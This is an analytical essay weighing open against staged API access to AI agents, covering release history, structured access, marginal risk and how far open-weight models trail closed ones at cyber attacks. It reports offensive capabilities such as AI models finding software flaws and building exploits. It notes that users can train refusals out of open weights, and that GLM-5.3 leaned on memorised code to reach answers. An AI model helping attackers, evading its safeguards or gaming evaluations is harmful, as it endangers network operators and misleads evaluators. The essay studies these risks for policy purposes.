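# Open or staged API access to AI agents, and what guardrails cost

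## What an agentic API provides, and what open and staged access mean

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result until the task ends. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to such models through an agentic application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send tasks to a model that can call tools. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, stay on the provider's computers. Customers use agents to write and repair software, to operate a computer through its screen and keyboard, and to search networks for flaws.

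Searching for flaws is dual-use work because it helps both people who want to fix a system and people who want to break into it, and a provider often cannot tell from a request which of the two it is serving. Providers can open this capability to every developer who pays, or release it in stages to users whom they have vetted and whose activity they monitor. They also add guardrails, which are mechanisms that stop, redirect or limit what a model does while it is in use. Guardrails make the model somewhat less useful to people with honest purposes. Choosing sensibly between these arrangements depends on what a provider can observe and stop.

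### One repair job, step by step

Suppose a program fails a test and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The agent software runs on the programmer's machine, while the model runs remotely. OpenAI explains that its coding agent, Codex CLI, works this way, sending requests over the web to the company's API.

The software first assembles a prompt. According to InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, Codex's prompt contains general instructions such as coding standards, a list of the tools the model may call, and the input itself, which can include text, images, project files and details of the local environment.

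The model can only write tool calls; it cannot open a file or run a test itself. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool and gives its input, such as a command that runs the program's tests. Each call carries a unique identifier, according to *Handle tool calls*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. The response then stops. With Anthropic's API, the developer's code runs the tool on the developer's own system and sends the output back in a new message. The model reads the output, requests the file that contains the error, proposes an edit and requests the tests again. Once they pass, it writes a short message to the programmer and the loop ends.

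Each request resends the whole conversation, so the prompt grows as the work goes on. OpenAI warns that a long task can exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Resending the conversation also helps with privacy. The software blogger Vaughan (2026) notes in *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* that the provider does not have to store anything between requests, which suits customers who refuse storage on the provider's servers. Even a provider that stores nothing still receives the full history with each request, so it can judge the tenth call in light of the previous nine.

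Who can see a step, and who can stop it, follows from where it runs.

| Step | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop | What only the customer can see or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The prompt, the tool list, any files in it, and the account it came from | The request, before the model answers | Files and systems left out of the prompt; the person at the keyboard |
| Tool call | The proposed command and its input | The call, before it reaches the customer | Whether the agent software asks for approval, runs the command or rejects it |
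| Action on the customer's machine | Nothing directly | Nothing | The command while it runs, and everything it changes |
| Result | Whatever the customer's software sends back | Any further answer from the model | Output that the software shortens or omits |
| Next request | The conversation so far | The rest of the task, or the whole account | Changes already made |

The provider cannot see the action itself. If the agent deletes a folder when it should have edited a file, the provider learns of the deletion from the next message, and only if the customer's software reports it. Closing the account at that point ends the task but does not restore the folder.

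### Model, API, SDK and hosted tools

The phrase "releasing an agent" conflates several products. The model produces text, including tool calls. The API gives customers access to the model, with accounts, prices and usage limits. An SDK, or software development kit, supplies the agent loop, tool connections and permission settings that a developer would otherwise have to write. Anthropic's SDK, for example, includes Tool Runner, which automatically handles the tool calls and results that customers using only the API must handle themselves.

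Developers can write the loop themselves instead of using the SDK, so guardrails built into an SDK apply only to customers who choose to build on it. The agent software can also run without the provider's model. Vaughan reports that Codex CLI has a setting that points it at a model on the user's own computer, in which case no request reaches OpenAI's API. If a provider closes an account, the customer loses access to the provider's model but still has the agent software.

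That matters more if the software around the model accounts for much of what an agent can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a model of modest ability becomes a powerful agent when it runs in a loop with tools and lasting memory, and that the capability lies as much in this scaffolding as in the model. If so, the customer builds part of the capability where the provider can't see it.

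Hosted tools run on the provider's machines instead of the customer's. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's machines. With server tools, one request can trigger several searches or code runs before an answer comes back, without involving the customer's application. Anthropic caps the number of rounds, after which the customer's software has to send the conversation back for the work to continue. OpenAI offers a similar hosted workspace, where the model proposes commands and OpenAI runs them in an isolated environment with its own files and restricted network access. If the programmer moved the failing program into such a workspace, the provider could watch the tests run and halt them midway. The move would separate the agent from the office network,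 but the programmer could no longer approve each command.

### Why an agent is a different thing to release

An agent's tool call takes effect as soon as the customer's software runs it, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer does nothing until a person acts on it. *Inside the Codex Agent Loop* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of ordinary work with Codex, in which a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine and the closing message merely marks the end. A provider that screened only the closing message would therefore miss the agent's actions.

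Agents also take many steps on a single task. One exchange with Codex can contain dozens of rounds of model output and tool use, according to Vaughan's *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026), and OpenAI allows for hundreds of tool calls before the agent reports back. The person who set the task may see very little of this work. Each call can look innocent on its own (read a file, list a folder, open a connection), so a reviewer has to judge the whole sequence.

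Because each request carries its own history, a customer can run fifty agents by opening fifty conversations, without needing a second copy of the model's weights. The provider restrains this by limiting how many requests an account may send. A person typing one question at a time into a chatbot would seldom notice that limit.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, put these differences on a scale of autonomy. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within one turn, with a person confirming. At level 2, it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start sub-agents or change its own deployment. Toh and Jain would restrict access to levels 3 and 4 even when the model's raw ability is moderate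 because, they argue, autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction.

The scale is a proposal, and its levels are coarse, but it shows that a provider can approve a model for release without knowing how much autonomy customers will give it. The same model is at level 1 when the programmer approves every command and at level 3 when the programmer grants it standing permission and leaves it unattended. The customer's software largely determines which level applies.

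The customer and the user may also be different parties. Ansari distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who builds it into a service, the end user who types requests, and the person who writes the scaffolding. Vetting the company that holds the account does not vet the people who use that company's product.

### Open access, staged access and open weights

Open access means that any customer who signs up and accepts the terms can use the API, without individual vetting. It differs from open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can download and run them, and the developer can neither monitor the copies nor recall them. A developer can offer open API access while keeping the weights private, as the developers of the most widely used commercial models have done.

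Staged release opens a capability to larger and larger groups over time. Tiered access gives different users different capabilities or guardrails at the same time, depending on who they are and what they do. Staged access covers both, and in practice they mix, because the early users of a staged release are a privileged tier while that stage lasts.

The standard map of these options comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. It has six levels:

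- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, where people use the model through a web page or chat service;
- access through the cloud or an API, which lets outsiders build on the model and study it more closely;
- downloadable, where the developer publishes the model and may keep back parts such as the training data;
- fully open, where the developer publishes everything.

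Moving towards the open end makes outside audits and research easier and misuse harder to control. Open weights occupy the two most open levels. Open and vetted API access share a single level, because Solaiman treats gating (choosing who gets access) as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or even a download. The dispute over agentic APIs is mostly about gating at that level, so an argument that shows only that APIs are safer than downloads does not address it.

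Staged release fits the gradient less well because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe access at a given point. Solaiman classes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as staged because it was released in stages, but adds that today it would count as downloadable. A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

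A developer can widen access in stages, as OpenAI did with its image generator DALL·E 2. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), 200 artists, researchers and trusted users had access that spring. OpenAI then admitted 1,000 people a week, opened a paid beta to more than a million, and dropped the waitlist in September, when it had over 1.5 million users. A stage can also limit access to one purpose. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) gave safety researchers API access to models not yet on sale, and allowed the company to read their prompts and the model's answers and to end their access. In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing also staged access by offering a model with strong cyber abilities to selected organisations first.

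### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the idea behind all of these arrangements. The developer controls how users interact with the system, both to keep them from doing harm with it and to keep them from getting around that restriction by modifying or copying the system. Some controls are built into the software, and others are procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to make medical diagnoses can ask customers what they intend to do and turn away those who plan to diagnose, rather than remove medicine from the training data.

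Shevlane bases his argument on the fact that software is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Withholding information works well for plain facts, such as a patient's record. It works badly for know-how, because the recipient knows either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for any purpose, good or bad. Researchers at Microsoft had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers they feared would offend. They published the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users could then get nothing out of it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which would give them the whole chatbot. People who share information also cannot take it back or prevent the recipient from passing it on.

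An API avoids these difficulties because it lets customers use the system without giving them a copy of it. The developer can set rules for use, check whether customers follow them, change them later, and withdraw access from one customer or a capability from everyone. The developer can't reliably do any of this when customers run their own copies.

Shevlane's argument carries over only partly to agents. It was about models that return text, where all of the model's output passes through the interface. With an agent, each proposed action and each reported result passes through the interface, but the action itself happens outside it. Rules and revocation still work, since an agent that loses access to its model stops choosing actions, but they only affect the agent's next step. Preventing harm from a single step requires a control that acts before the call goes out, or one on the customer's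 side.

Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. He adds that open publication lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it, so "democratising" the use of AI can undermine democratic control over it. This distinction is a good one, but it answers the objection only where an outside body sets the terms, and in the early cases the developer decided alone.

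### From GPT-2 to agents

The argument over releasing models in stages began in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to publish GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It published a much smaller version instead. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), as updated that May, defined staged release as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to assess its effects. The company's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, says that OpenAI released a model of 124 million parameters in February, one of 355 million in May, one of 774 million in August, and the full model nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied misuse,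 bias and the detection of machine-written text.

Researchers immediately disagreed about the delay, which some thought was a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at danger without providing evidence.

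By the final stage, a survey by Cornell researchers had found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI said the small increase over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release the full model. But a partner institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. It also reported that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so delaying release was becoming less effective.

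OpenAI concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models among research partners, was a likely foundation for responsible publication. The GPT-2 trial supports a weaker claim. Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse mainly by watching public forums, and conceded that they could not rule it out among skilled criminals or states. Even if there had been no misuse, we could not tell whether caution had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. The stages did provide time, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, describes as their purpose. The survey proposes that a neutral board choose the early users, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Shevlane says GPT-2's release was not structured access, because OpenAI controlled which files it published and when, but had no control over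 them afterward.

With GPT-3, OpenAI changed its method and offered the model only through an API, in a private beta for approved customers (OpenAI, 2020). It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few smaller firms could afford to run such a large model themselves, and an API would let the company respond to misuse. Customers had to pass a review before their applications went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and how risky the application was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with abuse. Applications that let users generate any text in any quantity counted as especially open to misuse.

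OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021. By then, VentureBeat reported, GPT-3 already ran in more than 300 applications. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with safeguards: models that followed instructions better, a free content filter for developers, and monitoring for misuse. It still reviewed applications before launch, so anyone in a supported country could experiment immediately but needed approval to release a finished product. A few months later, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) attributed the change to greater confidence that the company could detect and respond to misuse.

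Part of that confidence came from having guessed wrong. OpenAI had expected political disinformation and capped the length of outputs to limit it, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. The company stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, some of which it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and the roleplay of racist fantasies. Both camps can cite this history, because a small beta limited the damage while OpenAI was focused on the wrong risks, but the company learned what the main risks were only from real customers' use. However, this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which had a product to sell.

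All of this concerned a model that returned text. OpenAI added function calling, its name for tool calls, to the API in 2023. Anthropic let its Claude models operate a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard in 2024, and in 2025 both companies offered SDKs for building agents. Each addition went into an API already open to any developer in a supported country. When providers later wanted to vet the users of particular capabilities, they had to restrict access to parts of a service that their customers knew as open.

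## The arguments for open access

The case for letting any paying developer use an agentic API rests on five premises:

1. Most people use agents for good purposes, and restrictions burden all of them.
2. Defenders, small firms and researchers lose most when providers ration access.
3. Similar capabilities soon become available elsewhere, so withholding a model achieves little.
4. Wide use exposes faults that testing misses.
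5. Whoever controls access gains power over customers and competitors.

The claim about similar capabilities needs the most scrutiny because it is the only one of the five that concerns how much harm open access would add. Researchers have tried to measure this added harm.

### Most use is beneficial

OpenAI made this argument in June 2026, when it launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of companies at the US government's request (around 20, according to Axios in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that government involvement in choosing who gets a model should not become permanent practice, because developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners have to go without the best tools in the meantime. The company accepted the arrangement as a short-term step because it thought this was the surest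 way to a general release within weeks. It did not object to government testing, and it chose a phased release partly for its own safety reasons.

OpenAI gives no figure for the share of use that is beneficial, and that figure alone would not show whether open access does more good than harm, since one break-in at a hospital can do more harm than thousands of code repairs do good. Suppose a share *p* of uses is harmful, with average harm *h*, and the rest bring average benefit *b*. By this crude measure, open access does more good than harm if (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *h*. If one use in 10,000 is harmful, the average harmful use must do 9,999 times as much harm as the average honest use does good for the totals to be equal. Nobody has a reliable value of *h* for agents that search for software flaws, so people who agree that nearly all use is honest can still disagree about access.

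The count should also exclude anything that would happen without the restriction. If another model can give the same help, turning a criminal away prevents nothing, and an honest programmer loses little.

To address rare but severe misuse, OpenAI keeps access broad and restricts harmful requests. It trains the model to refuse them, checks output automatically and reviews suspicious accounts. Based on its own assessment before release, the company expects this combination to help defenders substantially while constraining attackers, though it admits that legitimate work will sometimes be interrupted.

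### Who loses from rationing

A provider that admits only a few early users has good reason to start with the organisations whose software most people depend on. Smaller firms have to wait, as do researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, argues that defenders need these tools too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. Delangue says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

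Some evidence supports Papadatos's view. When a software maker publishes a repair, it shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who has not yet received the update. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Giving the hospital the same model would not make its update arrive sooner. However, Papadatos's conclusion that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" is about weights. The provider of an open API can still watch for attacks and close accounts.

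Small security firms have already found many flaws without the most restricted models. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, says that his company AISLE, whose AI system finds and repairs flaws, had made more than 180 externally validated discoveries in over 30 software projects. It had been working since mid-2025, well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If so, being excluded from that model hindered AISLE less than the argument from rationing implies.

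This problem applies to the case for open access generally, because two of its premises are in tension. The better the available substitutes are, the less exclusion hurts both honest and dishonest users. An advocate could reply that a slightly worse model hurts defenders more, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all. But Fort himself argues that cheap models can make up for lower quality by searching everything.

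### Marginal risk and the Mythos Preview replications

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a framework for assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. The paper is about open weights, but the comparison works for an API too. Suppose a criminal wants to find a flaw in a company's web server. If a model he can download today would find it at a similar cost, opening a new API adds almost no risk. If he would otherwise have to hire a specialist for a month, the API adds a good deal of risk.

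Each capable model published raises the baseline for this comparison, so the next one adds less marginal risk even while total harm rises. Every developer can then truthfully say that its release adds little to what its rivals offer.

In April 2026 some critics argued that the marginal risk of Mythos Preview was already low. Anthropic had said the model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had limited it to selected organisations. Fort tested cheaper models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and concluded the system around a model matters more than the model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported his results and those of another study as evidence that small open models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased.

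Fort gave eight inexpensive models a function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, explained how the function fitted into the system, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight models, most of them open-weight, found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. Their results varied widely on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as sound.

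Fort had done part of the models' work by choosing the code for them to examine. He acknowledges that these were not end-to-end tests and argues that well-designed software around a model would narrow down the code. The code-security company Semgrep tried a harder version, giving five models whole files and asking each to find the vulnerability. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that no model produced a completely correct finding on the OpenBSD flaw in eight runs each. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, picking out the right function in all eight runs but making it the main finding in only one. Semgrep counted that model as open-source, although Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API.

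The closed models in Semgrep's test also failed, and the test did not include Mythos Preview, so the result is weak evidence about the gap between open and closed models. It does show how much easier the task becomes once someone has picked out the right few lines of code.

A reader, Chase Brower, found another weakness in Fort's study by giving one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, in which it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions of the code. Every model found the real flaw every time, but three also reported a flaw in the repaired code every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all its runs. Anyone who ran the other models over a whole operating system would have to sort through many false reports.

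The replications also mostly did not test Anthropic's main concern, which was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into parts of exploits and combine these into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Fort did ask his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several suggested plausible approaches, but none arrived at Mythos Preview's solution, and he did not check whether their suggestions would work. He accepts that Mythos Preview may really be ahead in this creative step. Epoch AI likewise concludes from its index of cyber benchmarks that the model was a big jump in exploit development.

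Fort did show that cheap models could already explain some serious flaws once somebody had pointed them to the right code. An expert attacker who can find that code gets real help from these models, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview did nothing to prevent this. A novice would still have had to find the code and build the attack. Fort's conclusion also suits AISLE, whose product is the kind of surrounding system he considers decisive.

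### How far open-weight models trail

Even if nobody could download an equivalent of Mythos Preview in April, somebody might publish one soon afterwards. Several groups have estimated this delay by matching a leading open-weight model with a closed one that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared general capability for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed GLM-5.2 the same month.

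| Measurement | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2: 4 months; DeepSeek V4-Pro: 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2: just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2: about 4 months |
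| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3: 6 to 7 months |

Edwards and Emberson used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are uncertain by more than that. Epoch AI puts the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 (range 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 at 158.2 (range 155.4 to 165.8). Because the ranges overlap, comparing any single pair of models gives an unreliable estimate of the gap. An overall score can also hide differences between subjects, and Epoch later estimated a longer gap for cyber work than for general capabilities.

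AISI used 70 short tasks to test particular skills, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. The tasks ranged from technically minded beginner to expert level, and each model had five attempts at each. AISI tested longer work on simulated company networks. The one it describes in most detail takes 32 steps to break into fully, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over 10 runs each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

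AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks. The networks also lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company, so success there does not mean a model could break into one. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2.

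It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. But Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

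For that reason, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren was early in declaring the argument over. His *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict powerful offensive tools to people with good intentions. But GLM-5.2, then probably the strongest open-weight model, matched closed models from before Mythos Preview, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable at cyber work than the best closed American models. Even Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored only 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, according to CAISI. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, as The Decoder reported.

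Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 in August strengthened Uren's position. Anthropic used ExploitBench to test the model against the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On that test, an open-weight model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

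Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a rival's open model is dangerous, but an outside test supports the same conclusion. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) qualifies this result with a separate test, in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had memorised in training contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that has been there from the start. Irregular has seen closed models do this as well, so the problem affects the scores of both open and closed models.

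### What a few months are worth

If the lag for dangerous cyber capabilities is between four and seven months, advocates of open access can argue that it is too short to justify shutting out most customers. Supporters of restricted release think those months are the reason to restrict access. Anthropic said it limited Mythos Preview so that defenders could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available, and AISI calls the lag a window for preparation.

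Whether the window is useful depends on who can act during it. If a few organisations maintain the software that everyone else runs, they can fix it in those months and protect people who never had access to the model. But if the flaws are in thousands of small programs and badly configured networks, most of the people who need to act won't have access, and will first encounter the capability when attackers use it.

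The lag also limits how long a restriction can be worthwhile. If a provider holds a model back for six months, people may be able to download an equivalent by then, and further delay would burden honest users considerably while adding little safety. But by then the provider probably has a stronger model with no downloadable equivalent. The argument from substitutes therefore becomes convincing for each capability only some months after it appears.

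Z.ai itself thought a short delay was worthwhile. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation.

### Learning from wide use

OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 announcement that no evaluation can cover every product configuration, multi-step attack or real workflow. This is a bigger problem with agents than with chatbots, because each customer connects different tools and grants different permissions. OpenAI had already learned this from the misuse of GPT-3. Brower's check of Fort's study is a small example of how outsiders help. Fort had thought to test whether the models could find a flaw, but not whether they could recognise a repair. Brower, a reader with access to one of the models, raised that question.

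But OpenAI draws a more cautious conclusion from the limits of testing than advocates of open access do. It cites uncertainty about how people will combine the model with other tools as a reason for stronger guardrails and a phased release. A provider may discover a fault in an agent only after the agent damages a customer's system, and would rather discover it when 20 customers are using the agent than when a million are.

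Twenty approved companies in a small preview are a poor sample of future customers. They are unlikely to include criminals, and they probably have more technical staff than most later customers. OpenAI tries to make up for the missing attackers with outside testers and automated attacks on its guardrails, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours. It also keeps a process for fixing weaknesses found later, which it would not need if earlier testing caught everything.

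These arguments make a stronger case for widening access quickly after a short preview than for opening to everyone on the first day. They also favour APIs over open weights, because a developer cannot fix a newly discovered fault in copies people have already downloaded.

### Power over customers and competitors

AISLE's position shows why businesses worry about control of access. The company uses Anthropic's models among others, and its system does much the same work as Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic offered Mythos Preview. When Anthropic chooses who may use its strongest model, it may be deciding the prospects of a customer that also competes with it. Fort warns that treating the restricted model as indispensable could "concentrate a critical defensive capability behind a single API", though he does not accuse Anthropic of shutting out rivals. A provider can have sound safety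 reasons for a decision that also suits its business, but outsiders cannot easily tell which reason prevailed.

Under open access, the provider no longer chooses who gets access, so a small firm can start on the same day as its largest competitor. But the provider still sets the price, and it can alter or retire the model or close an account. AISI lists as benefits of open weights that users can run them privately, without sending data to the developer, and that no provider can change or withdraw them. Someone mainly concerned about providers' power therefore has more reason to ask for open weights, or for an outside body to set the terms of access, as Shevlane proposed, than for an open API.

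Requiring government approval moves discretion over access from companies to officials, and leaves customers abroad dependent on a government that is not accountable to them. OpenAI's complaint on behalf of its "global partners" is partly about this, though the company could also lose sales.

Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, that AI may become a common good or "another advantage concentrated in the hands of the few", depending mostly on how people govern it. He does not think openness solves the problem, because an open licence is of little use to people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run the system. An API partly helps because the provider supplies the computers, but customers must pay and live in a country the provider serves. In another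 foreword, Stephanie Hung and Antonio Zaballos of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring full openness could increase misuse.

### Open access with and without guardrails

Letting anyone use an API is different from removing its guardrails, though people on both sides of this debate sometimes confuse the two. A provider can accept every paying customer and still block harmful requests, or vet customers strictly and block very little. OpenAI argues for making GPT-5.6 generally available with several layers of guardrails. Delangue and Fort argue for getting capable tools to more defenders, which a provider could do without removing its guardrails.

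Most of the premises support open admission but not the removal of guardrails. Small firms can benefit from an API that blocks attacks on other people's networks, and a provider can learn from wide use while blocking some requests. The argument from substitutes is the exception, because if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, blocking his requests achieves no more than denying him access, and both measures burden honest customers. But this argument justifies removing guardrails today only if the substitute already exists, and for the newest capabilities it usually does not, given the measured lag of several months.

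Open-weight releases come closest to realising the second claim. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits and attacks in the joint British and American test. Even when a developer has trained a model to refuse such requests, users who hold the weights can often undo that training. Anyone who favours publishing these models therefore accepts that some people will use them without guardrails, whether or not they want the same for commercial APIs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's support for broad access does not extend to publishing the weights of such models.

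## The arguments for staged release

Advocates of staged release can accept that nearly every customer is honest and that open-weight models will catch up within months, because their concern is the period before then. They argue that some capabilities help attackers before defenders can adapt, that a developer cannot know everything a new agent can do at launch, and that a wide release is hard to undo. They also worry that an agent may exceed its instructions even when its user is honest. These premises support different precautions. Choosing customers carefully, the usual precaution, does little to prevent an agent from exceeding its instructions.

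### Why attackers may gain first

A model that finds software flaws saves attackers and defenders the same amount of searching. An attacker can use a flaw the day it is found, but a defender has to confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else, and get everyone who runs the software to install it.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The flaw let an attacker take over certain machines remotely, without logging in. The kernel's developers published a fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still preparing theirs. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and had noticed strangers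 scanning the internet, apparently for this flaw. Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by then. The delay came after the flaw had been found and first fixed, so a model that was better at finding bugs would not have shortened it.

If defenders are generally this slow, giving them a new capability months before attackers get it should prevent some break-ins. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

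### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives examples. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, it combined several flaws into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. In OpenBSD, it found a flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it, and Fort later tested cheaper models on this flaw. Anthropic says the model made nearly all of its discoveries without human steering.

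Outside tests partly support these claims. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" and reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But AISI also found that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The immediate danger was therefore to weakly defended networks, and from skilled attackers who could supply what the model lacked.

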